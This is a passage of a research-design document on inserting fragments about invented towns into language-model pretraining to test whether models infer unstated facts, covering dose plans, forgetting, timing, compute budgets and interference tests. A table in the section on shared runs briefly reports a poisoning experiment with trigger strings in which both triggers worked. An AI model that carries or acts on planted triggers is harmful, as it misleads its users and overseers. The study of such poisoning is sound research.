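The low doses had more texts than the high ones. For every text with 256 copies, there were roughly 28 with none, 10 with one, 10 with four, 5 with 16 and 2 with 64. Texts with few copies have small effects, which take many examples to measure. After training on 256 copies, a model usually assigns the text a high probability, so a few examples are enough.

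A dose of 256 in *Hubble* usually meant one text repeated 256 times, but for a latent fact it means 256 different texts, each appearing once. The experimenter should therefore randomise whole towns to doses, not individual fragments. Wei and colleagues had a related problem with ELLie, a test of whether models understand sentences with omitted words. Many ELLie examples share a first sentence, and the random assignment gave different doses to examples that shared one. Models trained on the insertions scored above 50% even on examples that were never inserted, while models trained without the insertions scored near zero, so the team could not use ELLie to study dilution.

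The limit of one insertion per sequence matters more for latent facts than it did for *Hubble*. If two fragments about Zelbrin shared a sequence, the model could use the first distance to help predict the second without storing anything. Keeping the fragments in separate batches is also worthwhile, so that each counts as a separate exposure.

Each stretch of training should contain distances from all three reference cities in equal proportions. If all the distances from Delhi and Nairobi came early and the model forgot them, it could hardly distinguish Poland from Austria using only the distances from New York. The shuffled control should follow the same schedule.

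The towns with no fragments are as necessary as the twin run. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, re-ran the official 50-billion-token final stage of OLMo 2 1B's training with 7,814 documents inserted, and used the published run as the twin. They had paired candidate documents by source, length and difficulty, then randomly chosen one from each pair to insert. A single insertion of a scientific paper raised its log-probability by 0.023 nats per token more than its partner's. But the log-probability of the partners, which the model never saw, also rose by 0.042 nats per token relative to the twin. The model had become better at predicting scientific papers in general, and comparing only the twins would have made this look like memory of particular papers. Similarly, half a million sentences about distances might make a model more likely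 to name a European country for any unfamiliar town.

### A dose plan

The following hypothetical plan uses 60-token fragments in a run the size of Bordt and Pawelczyk's, with 210 billion tokens in 100,000 steps.

| Fragments per town | Towns | Total tokens | Share per town (parts per million) | Average spacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 16 | 100 | 0.1 million | 0.005 | 6,250 steps |
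| 64 | 100 | 0.4 million | 0.018 | 1,563 steps |
| 256 | 100 | 1.5 million | 0.073 | 391 steps |
| 1,024 | 100 | 6.1 million | 0.29 | 98 steps |
| 4,096 | 100 | 24.6 million | 1.17 | 24 steps |

The total is about 33 million tokens, or 0.016% of the run. Adding a shuffled control and a set of plainly stated facts at the same doses brings it to 98 million tokens, or 0.047%, still a smaller share than the insertions in *Hubble*'s smaller corpus. The top dose is a little below the 5,045 examples per city in *Connecting the Dots*, but it contains about four times as many separate observations because each fragment reports a new distance.

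Doses that rise by a factor of four cover a wide range with few levels. Three quarters of the inserted tokens belong to the top dose, so low doses add few tokens. Raising the number of towns from 100 to 400 at both 16 and 64 fragments would add only 4% to the total. The number of towns needed depends on how much the results vary between towns, so choosing it requires a sample-size calculation. A multiple of eight, such as 104, also helps because the shuffled control swaps names among groups of eight towns.

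The plan must also account for how much evidence each dose contains. By the calculation used for Zelbrin, an ideal reader would give Poland a probability of about 66% after 16 typical fragments and 95% after 64, and would be practically certain after 256. At 16 fragments, a weak result may only mean that the evidence is ambiguous. Beyond 256, an ideal reader would learn almost nothing new from more fragments, so any further gain must come from how the model learns. It may extract little from each fragment or forget much of what it extracts.

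### What one exposure leaves behind

Chang and colleagues (2024) measured this forgetting in the most detail. To compare exact copies with paraphrases, they used first-generation OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, at checkpoints taken after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They restored the optimiser state (the running averages that training uses to compute each adjustment) and kept the original data, apart from the passages they inserted.

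GPT-4 wrote the 120 passages. Training included 40 of them once, 40 as ten exact copies and 40 in ten different wordings, with 100 steps between repeats. Each passage had 15 incomplete test sentences: five copied, five reworded and five that combined several statements. After the last insertion, training continued on ordinary data for about 1,500 steps.

The log-probability of the right ending jumped after each exposure, then fell. The jump took several steps to complete, because the optimiser spreads the influence of one batch over the updates that follow. Chang and colleagues therefore defined the peak as the highest value within 50 steps of the exposure, and used two measures:

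$$\text{effectivity} = \ell_{\text{peak}} - \ell_{\text{before}}$$

$$\text{retainability}(t) = \frac{\ell_{t} - \ell_{\text{start}}}{\ell_{\text{last peak}} - \ell_{\text{start}}}$$

Here $\ell_{\text{before}}$ is the log-probability just before an exposure, $\ell_{\text{start}}$ is its value before the first exposure, and $\ell_t$ is its value $t$ steps after the last peak. Effectivity is the rise in log-probability from one exposure. Retainability is the fraction of the total gain that remains after $t$ steps, and it equals 1 at the peak.

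Effectivity was higher in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the smaller one, and highest at the first exposure. It did not improve with further pretraining, even when the team trained all three checkpoints at the same learning rate. They concluded that models learn facts by accumulating small gains faster than they lose them, and that more data helps mainly because it repeats more facts often enough for the model to learn them.

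Retainability fell in roughly a straight line against the logarithm of time. The slope, called the decay constant, is the fraction of the gain lost each time the elapsed training grows tenfold. The point where the line reaches zero estimates how much training would erase the gain. An appendix gives these points as logarithms of the number of tokens. The logarithms must be in base 10, because natural logarithms would put the points within a single batch. The results below are for the 7-billion-parameter model at the middle checkpoint.

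| Test sentence | Decay constant, exact copies | Decay constant, paraphrases | Gain gone after, exact copies | Gain gone after, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | 0.25 | 0.21 | 105 billion tokens | 230 billion tokens |
| Reworded | 0.25 | 0.23 | 95 billion tokens | 87 billion tokens |
| Combination | 0.20 | 0.15 | 210 billion tokens | 760 billion tokens |

The gain on combination sentences was the smallest but usually faded most slowly, which is encouraging for latent facts. In the smaller model's last checkpoint, however, with exact copies, it faded as fast as the gain on copied sentences. The advantage of paraphrases is also less certain than it appears in the table. In the smaller model's middle checkpoint, gains on copied and reworded sentences faded slightly faster after training on paraphrases than after training on exact copies.

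Batch size had a large effect. The gain on copied sentences from training on exact copies would be gone within about 3 billion tokens with 128 sequences per batch, compared with 105 billion with 2,048. Chang and colleagues recommended large batches for this reason. But the smaller batch also makes 16 times as many updates over the same number of tokens, so the difference is 37-fold in tokens but only a little over twofold in steps.

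They then proposed a learnability threshold. If the gap between a fact's appearances is longer than the time its gain takes to disappear, the gains never accumulate and the model never learns the fact, however long training lasts. This might explain why models are poor at rare facts. The estimated times for the smaller model, excluding the earliest checkpoint, ranged from 13 to 135 billion tokens. In the dose plan, 16 fragments are 13 billion tokens apart, at the bottom of that range, and the gaps at higher doses are well below it.

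This threshold is too uncertain to use as a cut-off. The team observed forgetting for only about 6 billion tokens, so every estimate for the larger model extrapolates at least elevenfold. They warned that the true threshold may differ from their estimates and would vary between facts. The existence of a threshold also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. The team describes forgetting as a power law but fits a straight line against the logarithm of time, which must eventually reach zero. A true power law would approach zero without reaching it, so each exposure would leave some trace.

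### What later work confirms and disputes

Later studies found the same jump and decline. Bordt and Pawelczyk saw both when they tracked individual batches in their own run. Banaei and colleagues scored every document at checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, and found no effect before a document appeared, then a rise and a decay. On average, 68% of the peak remained after 1,000 to 2,000 steps, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. This looks steeper than the decline Chang and colleagues measured. However, the first reading came an average of 495 steps after the exposure, after the true peak had passed, and dividing by a lower peak exaggerates the later slope.

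Gains also accumulate, at least for exact copies. In the same experiment, the effect on scientific papers grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of copies, from 0.023 nats per token for one copy to 0.73 for 32. It is an open question whether the effects of different fragments about one town would also add up proportionally.

The evidence for a threshold is mixed. *Hubble* offers some support, since text inserted only early in training left little trace in the final model. But in Bordt and Pawelczyk's run, leaked benchmark questions that appeared 144 times early in training still had a measurable effect at the end, roughly 150 billion tokens later. *Learning Under Forgetting* (2026) derives a similar threshold from a simplified mathematical model, in which a pattern survives only if training repeats it often enough to offset forgetting. In its neural network experiments, changing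 the timing of the same number of occurrences also changed retention, so the dose alone doesn't fully describe the treatment.

*Octen-WebGR* (2026) trained models to retrieve web pages by generating an identifier for each. Forgetting followed the cumulative learning rate after an exposure (the sum of the learning rates of all later steps) rather than the number of steps, the usual measure of time. The models remembered examples followed by 5,900 steps at a very low learning rate as well as they remembered later ones. When the learning rate rose in proportion to the batch size, larger batches produced a bigger initial gain that faded at the same rate. Chang and colleagues left the learning rate unchanged when they cut the batch size, so the extra updates probably explain much of the faster forgetting they saw.

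The text that follows an exposure may also affect how well the model retains the fact. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) taught a model one fact, followed by ten others. The model still answered 44 to 48% of questions about the first fact correctly when the later facts came as varied examples, but only 8 to 9% when they came as repeated statements. The wording of the first fact made little difference, which is another reason not to expect paraphrases to protect much against forgetting. Ordinary pretraining text is extremely varied, so its effect is presumably closer to that of the varied examples. The log-probability of a fact could also stay raised after the model had stopped answering questions about it correctly, so an experiment that scored only answers would overestimate forgetting.

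### When to insert the fragments

Wei and colleagues tested the effect of timing by training six 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and confining the insertions to one half or one quarter of the run. The final model had not memorised text that appeared only in the first quarter. Text that appeared only in the last quarter was memorised more strongly than the same text spread over the whole run. In intermediate checkpoints, memorisation rose until the insertions ended and then declined.

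The effect of the early copies faded even though they were only about 47 steps apart, with 256 copies in a quarter of the run. Each copy had a strong immediate effect because the learning rate was highest in that part of training, apart from a short warm-up. But 36,000 more steps followed, many of them at a learning rate high enough to overwrite that effect.

Banaei and colleagues, by contrast, found that early and late documents had almost the same effect at the end of their run. Their checkpoints showed that documents inserted in the first 4,000 of nearly 24,000 steps had reached a peak effect of 0.084 nats per token and kept 21% of it, while those inserted after step 20,000 had reached only 0.022 and kept 82%. Both ended at about 0.018. Early documents had a larger peak effect because the learning rate fell steadily to zero, but late ones had less time to fade. Anyone who had looked only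 at the final model would have concluded that it forgot nothing. On another learning rate schedule, the two differences would not cancel.

A model therefore retains the most from a fragment that arrives while the learning rate is still high and little training follows. *Octen-WebGR* reached the same conclusion for its web pages. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) also supports it. For data introduced only late in training, the best results came from keeping the learning rate high at first, then lowering it over the last 10 or 20% of the steps after the new data began. However, that study measured average loss on the late data, not how long a model remembers single facts.

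The fragments should go in while the learning rate is nearly constant, insertion should stop when the final decay begins, and the main measurement should be taken at the end of training. Bordt and Pawelczyk's schedule suits this because the learning rate changed little for most of the first 90,000 steps, then fell linearly to zero over the last 10,000. Those last 10,000 steps have the same total learning rate as only 5,000 steps at the full rate. Confining the insertions to the first 90,000 steps shortens every spacing in the dose plan by about a tenth.

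Stopping the fragments early also reduces a bias toward larger doses. If the fragments continued to the last step, the last one about a town with 4,096 fragments would appear about 24 steps before the measurement, while the last one about a town with 16 would appear nearly 6,000 steps before it on average. The larger dose would look more effective partly because its last fragment was more recent. With 10,000 steps of ordinary text at the end, the average gaps between the last fragment and the measurement become about 10,000 and 15,000 steps. At the rate of forgetting that Chang and colleagues measured, that difference amounts to only about 5% of the gain.

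The start of training is a poor place for fragments, because the model may not yet have the background knowledge to make inferences from them, such as where Nairobi is. Chang and colleagues found that the smaller model's log-probabilities fluctuated so much at its 168-billion-token checkpoint that they could not fit most of the decay curves. In a run of 210 billion tokens, that point comes four fifths of the way through. The *Hubble* models memorised text within 100 billion tokens, but a model can memorise text without knowing any geography.

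The main group should still be towns whose fragments are spread evenly through training, because naturally occurring hints would be scattered through a corpus. A smaller group of towns, with all their fragments placed just before the decay, gives the experiment its best chance of detecting inference. If the model fails to infer the hidden facts even for those towns, forgetting is unlikely to be the reason.

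### Fixed doses or a fixed target

Bordt and Pawelczyk's experiment on stated facts chose a target level of knowledge and adjusted the dose to reach it, whereas all the designs so far set the dose in advance and measure the result. They took four of the invented passages from Chang and colleagues' dataset and had GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, paraphrase each 10,000 times. Every 1,000 steps, a program measured the probability that the model being trained gave to the right answers to 16 questions, averaged over the four passages. The target rose linearly from zero to 0.08 by the end of training. The program doubled the number of texts for the next 1,000 steps if the result was more than 5% below the target, and halved it if the result was more than 5% above.

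This rule caused sudden bursts of insertions. From step 19,000 onwards, Bordt and Pawelczyk let the number change by at most 256 texts at a time, and from step 59,000 by at most 64. The measured probability remained noisy and ended at 0.05. The insertions varied between about 0.1 and 0.8 million tokens per 1,000 steps. From the total number of inserted tokens, they estimated that the model needed about 0.003% of its training data to learn the facts in one passage. They warned that the dose had varied throughout and that the machine-written paraphrases might be less informative than natural text.

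That share amounts to 6.5 million tokens per passage, about 26 times the dose plan's highest dose for a town. Each town has only one fact, whereas a passage contains many, but the plan's fragments never state the town's fact. Most effects are therefore likely to be sub-behavioural, meaning that they change probabilities too little to alter what the model says.

An adaptive run estimates how much text it takes to reach a chosen level under a particular control rule. It makes a good pilot because nobody has to guess the right dose beforehand. But it can't supply a dose-response curve, because the dose depends on the result. If the program controlled each town separately, the towns that were hardest for the model would receive the most fragments, and all the towns would finish near the same target. A plot of results against dose would then be flat or even slope downwards. Noise makes this worse,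 because one unlucky reading doubles the next batch of insertions.

If doses are fixed and randomly assigned, differences between groups of towns can be attributed to the dose, even when they are too small to affect the model's answers. The drawback is that the whole range of doses may prove too low or too high. A short adaptive pilot on a few towns, resumed from a checkpoint, could find a suitable range first. The pilot would need a shuffled control that received the same number of fragments at the same steps as the real towns, regardless of its own readings. Otherwise the program would keep adding text for the control, which would never reach the target.

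## Choosing a training run and counting its cost

Researchers could inject the same planned doses while training a model from scratch, while continuing to train a published checkpoint, or only during the last stage of a run. Some public models were already trained on inserted text, and testing them costs almost nothing. These approaches suit different questions, but the budget usually rules some out first.

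### The cost of a run

Training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Predicting the next token takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. The formula leaves out the comparisons between tokens, which add little when sequences are short.

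For the run of Bordt and Pawelczyk, with 1.5 billion parameters and 210 billion tokens, this gives about 1.9 × 10²¹ operations. Nvidia's H100 processor can do at most about 989 trillion of the usual 16-bit operations per second. Real training runs reach only a fraction of that peak, called the utilisation. At 40%, the run would take

$$\frac{1.89 \times 10^{21}}{0.4 \times 989 \times 10^{12} \times 3{,}600} \approx 1{,}300 \text{ H100-hours}$$

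A model with 8 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens would need about 17,000.

Actual runs differ a lot from these estimates. Bordt and Pawelczyk trained for 15 days on eight H100s, or 2,880 H100-hours, which implies they used only 18% of peak speed. Wei and colleagues used A100s, an older processor with slightly less than a third of the H100's peak speed. Per 100 billion tokens, their 1-billion-parameter models took 1,130 A100-hours and their 8-billion-parameter models took 7,620, both roughly half of peak speed. If H100s ran at that efficiency, the estimate of 17,000 hours would fall to about 12,000, while at Bordt and Pawelczyk's it would rise to 37,000. A short timing test on the actual hardware is therefore worth doing before fixing a budget.

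The budget also needs to cover runs that don't appear in the final paper. At the reported speeds, training the 21 *Hubble* models would take about 126,000 A100-hours, but the project used about 200,000. Wei and colleagues don't break down the difference, but it presumably includes pilot experiments, evaluation and training on slower early set-ups.

H100 rental prices change quickly and vary between providers. At a hypothetical $3 per GPU-hour, the 1.5-billion-parameter run would cost about $4,000 at 40% utilisation and $8,600 at the speed Bordt and Pawelczyk achieved. The 8-billion-parameter run would cost between $36,000 and $110,000.

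### Four ways to run the experiment

| Approach | Example | H100-hours at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Train from scratch | 1.5 billion parameters, 210 billion tokens | 1,330 |
| Resume from a checkpoint | 7 billion parameters, 50 billion tokens | 1,470 |
| Inject only in the final stage | 1.5 billion parameters, 50 billion tokens | 320 |
| Test models that already contain insertions | The *Hubble* models | Almost none |

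Only training from scratch covers all of pretraining. Some fragments arrive before the model has learned where Nairobi is, and what it learns from the early ones has to last through the rest of training. But if the number of tokens grows in proportion to the number of parameters, compute grows with the square of the model's size. A 7-billion-parameter version of Bordt and Pawelczyk's run would therefore take 22 times as much compute, or about 29,000 H100-hours.

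The small budget also limits the model's factual knowledge. Bordt and Pawelczyk compared OLMo 2 1B after 210 billion tokens with the fully trained version, trained on 4 trillion. Their average scores over 16 benchmarks were close, at 43.0% and 45.8%, but the gap was wider on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, at 41.4% and 50.0%. An experiment on latent facts depends on this kind of knowledge, so the average understates the disadvantage of a short run.

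Resuming from a checkpoint reduces the compute needed to test larger models and ensures that the model already has the background knowledge. Several versions of the experiment can also branch from the same checkpoint. However, only the text in the resumed stretch dilutes the fragments. In 50 billion tokens, 256 fragments make up about four times the share they would in 210 billion. The results therefore apply to hints added late in training, and don't show what happens to hints from the first months of a long run.

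Without the saved optimiser state, a resumed run starts with no record of recent updates, and the resulting disturbance could hide a small effect. Even with that state, a sudden change in the data can disrupt training. In Bordt and Pawelczyk's tests, replacing 5% of the text in a resumed run slightly worsened the model's predictions on ordinary text. The fragments in the dose plan, including controls, would make up only about 0.2% of the text in a resumed run of 50 billion tokens.

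Training only the final stage takes even less compute. Banaei and colleagues inserted documents into the last 50 billion tokens of OLMo 2 1B's training, so they could use the published model as the twin. However, the learning rate is falling to zero at this stage, so late fragments barely change the parameters, and little text follows that could erase their effect. Developers also tend to use a different mix of data here. A positive result would show that a model can combine diluted hints under some conditions, but a negative result would be weak evidence about the rest of pretraining.

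Models already trained with insertions can be used for a first test. Wei and colleagues trained the *Hubble* models on chats that reflect a speaker's persona without describing it, then gave them a username and asked them to pick the right persona from ten candidates. The models did little better than guessing. When given the persona and asked to pick the username, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens was right 34% of the time for chats it had seen 64 times, compared with 10% for guessing.

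This is weak evidence of inference, because the chats nearly state the persona and a model can answer by recalling a single conversation. The *Hubble* models are more useful for rehearsing the measurements, because they were trained on stated facts at known doses, with two model sizes and two corpus sizes. An analysis that can't detect stated facts at low doses is unlikely to detect latent ones.

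### What the open models provide

An experimenter who wants to edit a run needs the training text in its original order, the training code, and checkpoints with their optimiser states. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues designed *Pythia* (2023) for this kind of research. Its 16 models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the same data in the same order. *Pythia* provides 154 checkpoints for each model and tools for reconstructing the exact sequence of training batches. EleutherAI's *Pythia-1B GPT-NeoX Checkpoints*, a separate download for the 1-billion-parameter model, includes the optimiser states.

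| Models | Parameters | Training tokens | Data order | Optimiser states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pythia* | 70 million to 12 billion | About 300 billion | Same for every model, with tools to rebuild it | Public for the 1B model |
| OLMo 2 | 1.5, 7, 13 and 32 billion | 4 trillion for the two smallest | Public | Public |
| *Hubble* | 1 and 8 billion | 100 or 500 billion | Fixed, with and without insertions | Not among the listed components |
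| Bordt and Pawelczyk's models | 179 million to 2.7 billion | 210 billion | OLMo 2's, with the changes published | Not among the listed components |

All four projects publish their checkpoints, data and code. *Pythia* has the widest range of sizes, but its models are old and comparatively weak. When Wei and colleagues gave several models the same easy science questions, *Pythia*'s 1-billion-parameter model got 49% right, compared with 66% for the *Hubble* model trained on 500 billion tokens and 74% for OLMo 2 1B.

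OLMo 2 is therefore the best starting point for most experiments. The software that Bordt and Pawelczyk released can run continued-pretraining experiments on both OLMo 2 and its successor, Olmo 3. Anyone planning to resume Olmo 3 or a *Hubble* model should first check that the optimiser state for the chosen checkpoint is available.

Another advantage of OLMo 2 1B is that most of a twin run already exists. Bordt and Pawelczyk gave their model the same initial parameters and batches as the published one, apart from their insertions, and the same learning rate until their final decay began at step 90,000. For a fair comparison, they took the published checkpoint at that step and trained it through the same final 10,000 steps without the insertions. This gave them a complete twin for a tenth of the compute of a full run, or about 130 H100-hours at 40% utilisation. The saving is available only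 for model sizes that the OLMo developers have trained.

The dataset contains about 3.9 trillion tokens in random order, and Bordt and Pawelczyk's model used only the first 210 billion. The rest consists of unseen documents of the same kind, which they used for replacement text and for measuring general performance.

### Editing and replaying training batches

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues set out a general procedure for changing part of a published run:

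1. Choose the test questions and the stretch of training to change.
2. Find the documents in that stretch that might affect the answers.
3. Edit or replace those documents, restore the checkpoint just before them, and repeat the training with the original optimiser state and learning rate.

They tried to keep everything else in place. For over 96% of the documents they replaced, the substitute had exactly the same number of tokens. For the others, they shifted the rest of the sequence along and cut off the end. The replays ran for 500 steps on OLMo 2 1B and 150 on the 7-billion-parameter model. By the cost formula, 500 steps of the smaller model take less than seven H100-hours.

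Their results show that all the evidence for a real fact can be hard to find. They took facts that a model had just learned, such as the capital of France, and removed every recent document that mentioned both the subject and the answer. Accuracy fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points higher than if the model had always given the most common answer. Some of the remaining knowledge may have come from earlier batches, as well as from documents that the search missed. To suppress the learning completely, they had to remove every document that mentioned either the subject or the answer, which meant replacing between 17% and 44% of the documents.

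For an invented town, the second step is trivial, because the experimenter wrote all the evidence. To build a precise shuffled control, the experimenter replays the same stretch twice with the same sentences in the same positions, changing only the town names or distances. Nearly all of Zelbrin's distances have four digits, so editing them would rarely change the length of a fragment. The team made a similar edit in the paper's study of gender bias, swapping pronouns in documents that mentioned certain professions. This changed 0.4 to 0.7% of the tokens in the replayed stretch and reduced the models' bias.

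Replays also reveal noise that a single pair of twins would hide. When the team repeated the same stretch of training with the same data and starting state, the results still differed, probably because of how the training software divides calculations among processors. Across three supposedly identical runs of 150 steps, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 50 science questions had a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points. Each question was worth two points, so this is a difference of only a few answers, but an inferred fact could have an equally small effect. Part of any difference between twins therefore comes from this noise rather than the inserted text. The team ran every condition three to five times.

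### Sharing one run among many experiments

A full run is easier to afford if several research groups share it. Bordt and Pawelczyk put ten experiments into theirs.

| Experiment | Tokens changed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Stated facts about invented subjects | 26 million | The model answered a quarter of the questions |
| School mathematics problems | 180 million | 51.5% correct on five-step problems, against 5.8% without the insertions |
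| Leaked benchmark answers | 106 million | Replicated: more copies inflated scores more |
| Memorised secrets | 246 million | Replicated: rare tokens leaked most |
| Completing removed text | 1.1 billion | Replicated: the model still completed 74% of the sequences |
| Watermarks added to the model's input | 210 million | Detectable after training |
| Poisoning with trigger strings | 235 million | Replicated: both triggers worked |
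| Forgetting of whole batches | 19 million | Replicated: the gain appeared at once, then faded |
| News articles for research on unlearning | 152 million | No results reported |
| Random replacement text | 1.5 billion | No results reported |

Another research group designed the random-replacement experiment without knowing the details of the other experiments, as a trial of this kind of collaboration. The five replications are the main evidence that sharing a run does little harm. Each reproduced the general finding of an earlier study whose training run did not include these experiments, though the model and some of the datasets were different.

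The experiment on removed text also suggests that removing exact copies may not be enough to clean a corpus. Bordt and Pawelczyk found 1,000 sequences that the original model had memorised, many of them from software licences and other standard text, and removed every exact copy. The new model could still complete most of them word for word, presumably because near-copies remained. This is another reason to invent the town rather than use a real one.

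The insertions barely affected the model as a whole. Its average loss on unseen text (the negative log-probability per token) was 2.6100 nats, compared with 2.6088 for the twin. On 10,000 benchmark questions that no experiment had leaked, the model scored 55.15% and the twin 55.51%. Together the experiments changed 3.7 billion tokens, or 1.8% of the data. About 2.6 billion of those tokens were ordinary text from the unused part of the same dataset, so only around 0.55% of the training data differed in kind from what it replaced.

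Bordt and Pawelczyk also trained models with 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion parameters. The effects generally grew with model size, but not in the same way for every experiment. One poisoning attack worked on the smallest model, which could also answer some questions about the invented subjects but failed at even the simplest mathematics problems. The 546-million-parameter model learned to solve some of them. Inferring a country from distances could also require a minimum model size, so a failure in a very small model would be hard to interpret.

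These results and the small size of the dose plan should make it easier to ask the developers of a large open model to include a set of fragments. Bordt and Pawelczyk suspect fear of side effects is the main reason so few developers run experiments in their training data. They mention Apertus, an open Swiss model, as an exception.

### Testing whether the experiments interfere

Sharing a run is valid only if the experiments don't change each other's results. Let $Y_i^S$ be the result of experiment $i$ in a run that contains the set of experiments $S$. Bordt and Pawelczyk call the experiments independent if

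$$Y_i^{\{i\}} \stackrel{d}{=} Y_i^{\{i\} \cup T}$$

for every experiment $i$ and every set $T$ of other experiments. The symbol means that the two sides have the same probability distribution. In other words, adding or removing the other experiments makes no difference.

Checking this directly would take a separate training run for every combination, so they used a series of short resumed runs instead. They took a checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B at step 100,000 and trained it for 100 steps with about 1% of the text replaced by one experiment's data, then measured the results of all the experiments. They repeated this for each of the other experiments, and once with the data from all of them together. This produced a table of how much each experiment's data changes every result. To judge which changes exceeded ordinary fluctuations, they tracked the same measurements through 2,000 steps of training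 without insertions.

No experiment had a significant effect on another. Tests on a later checkpoint and on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters gave the same result. The method can't handle the removed-text experiment, because the checkpoint had already trained on that text. For the other nine experiments, the ten short runs take about a hundredth of the main run's compute, or 13 H100-hours at 40% utilisation.

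A second set of tests showed that the method can detect interference. Bordt and Pawelczyk replaced the experiments with the answers to one benchmark at a time. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, raised the score on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. They warn that experiments aimed at similar behaviour may influence each other in this way.

Hundreds of invented towns resemble one another, as two science benchmarks do, much more than ten unrelated experiments do. *Hubble* gives a direct example of interference between similar texts. WinoGrande, a test of common sense, consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences with different answers, and Wei and colleagues inserted only one sentence from each pair. Their models then did worse on the omitted sentences than on unrelated, unseen ones. The team's interference check would not have caught this,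 because it compared whole categories of inserted text, such as biographies and test questions.

Towns could weaken or strengthen the effect of each other's fragments. The model might confuse similar names, which would weaken the effect. A million sentences about distances might also teach the model to work out locations from distances, so that each fragment about Zelbrin has more effect than it would alone. The towns with no fragments show whether the model's answers have shifted for towns in general, but they can't reveal this second problem because they have no fragments that could become more effective.

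A variant of Bordt and Pawelczyk's test could measure it. Let $A$ be the fragments about a few target towns and $B$ the fragments about many others, and let $Y$ be the average log-probability of the right country for the target towns. The experimenter resumes the same checkpoint four times, with $A$, with $B$, with both and with neither, and calculates

$$\text{interaction} = \left(Y^{A \cup B} - Y^{B}\right) - \left(Y^{A} - Y^{\emptyset}\right)$$

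The first bracket is the effect of the target fragments when the other towns are present, and the second is their effect when the other towns are absent. If the towns are independent, the result should be close to zero. In a hypothetical version, $A$ has 400 fragments on each of eight towns and $B$ has 400 on each of 80 others. Together they would replace about 1% of the text in 100 steps. Repeating the test with 20 different sets of target towns would take 42 short runs, or about 56 H100-hours in total, because every set can share the runs with $B$ alone and with neither.

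Such a test packs in fragments much more densely than pretraining does, with four about each town in every step. It may also be too short for the model to learn a general skill of using distances. A stronger check is a second full run with only a tenth of the towns, at the same doses. If the remaining towns show the same gains as in the first full run, the removed towns had little influence. If the gains are smaller, the first run overestimates the effect of isolated hints. Some help from other towns is realistic, though, because ordinary web text also contains many distances between real places.

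### Dividing the budget

However many towns it contains, one run gives the results for only one model. Training the same design again with different initial parameters or a different order of documents could shift the gains for all the towns together. If each run has $K$ towns at a given dose, and the experimenter trains $R$ runs with new towns in each, the variance of the average gain is approximately

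$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{town}}^2}{RK}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\sigma_{\text{town}}$ is the standard deviation between towns in the same run. More towns reduce only the second term. Suppose, hypothetically, that the gain varies by 0.5 nats between towns and 0.03 between runs. One run with 100 towns then has a standard error of 0.058 nats. Increasing it to 400 towns brings this down to 0.039, and three runs with 100 towns each bring it down to 0.034. Extra towns are almost free, so they should come first, but no number of towns in a single run could get the error below 0.03.

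Nobody knows how much results for latent facts vary between runs. Bordt and Pawelczyk interpret *PolyPythias*, a study of fifty pretraining runs, as showing that pretraining is surprisingly stable when the initial parameters and data order change. That is encouraging for general performance, but an effect of a few hundredths of a nat could still vary a lot. Repeated runs need the least compute in small models, so it is sensible to estimate the variation there and assume that it is similar in larger ones.

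The following hypothetical budget assumes 210 billion tokens per full run and 40% utilisation.

| Run | H100-hours |
|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, with fragments | 1,330 |
| Its twin, final 10,000 steps only | 130 |
| 546 million parameters, with fragments, three seeds | 1,450 |
| A full twin for one of those seeds | 480 |
| 546 million parameters, with a tenth of the towns | 480 |
| 2.7 billion parameters, with fragments | 2,390 |
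| Short interference tests | 60 |
| **Total** | **6,320** |

At Bordt and Pawelczyk's actual speed, the total would be nearly 14,000 H100-hours, not counting failed runs. The largest model has no twin, because towns without fragments and shuffled towns in the same run provide most of the comparison. A twin is mainly useful for checking whether the fragments have shifted the model's answers about all unfamiliar towns, and one at each smaller size should be enough for that.

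With only 2,000 hours, the best choice would be the 1.5-billion-parameter run, its low-compute twin and a single 546-million-parameter run. Measuring how much an effect varies between seeds is less urgent until someone has observed the effect.

The three sizes in the full budget span only a factor of five. Resuming training of OLMo 2's models with 1.5, 7 and 13 billion parameters for 20 billion tokens each would cover a wider range. This would take about 1,800 H100-hours in total, or twice that with a twin for each. The results would be comparable with each other but not with those from the full runs, because the resumed models start with far more knowledge and have much less time to forget. If the budget can't cover both, the 2.7-billion-parameter run is the one to give up, because it adds less than a doubling in size for more than a third of the compute.

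## Measuring changes in log-probability

Most effects at the planned doses will probably be too small to show in the model's replies, so the experimenter has to measure the probabilities the model assigns to possible replies. Those probabilities also rise for reasons unrelated to inference.

### Why sampled answers miss small effects

A gain of $g$ nats multiplies a probability by $e^g$. If the right answer starts at a probability of 0.001, a gain of 1.6 nats raises it to only 0.005, and the model still gives some other answer 199 times out of 200. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.5 takes a gain of 6.2 nats.

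| Gain | Multiplies the probability by | Starting from 0.001 | Starting from 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 1.1 | 0.0011 | 0.14 |
| 0.4 nats | 1.5 | 0.0015 | 0.19 |
| 1.6 nats | 5.0 | 0.005 | 0.62 |
| 6.2 nats | 490 | 0.49 | Impossible |

The last column starts from an even guess among eight countries, which leaves room for a gain of at most 2.1 nats.

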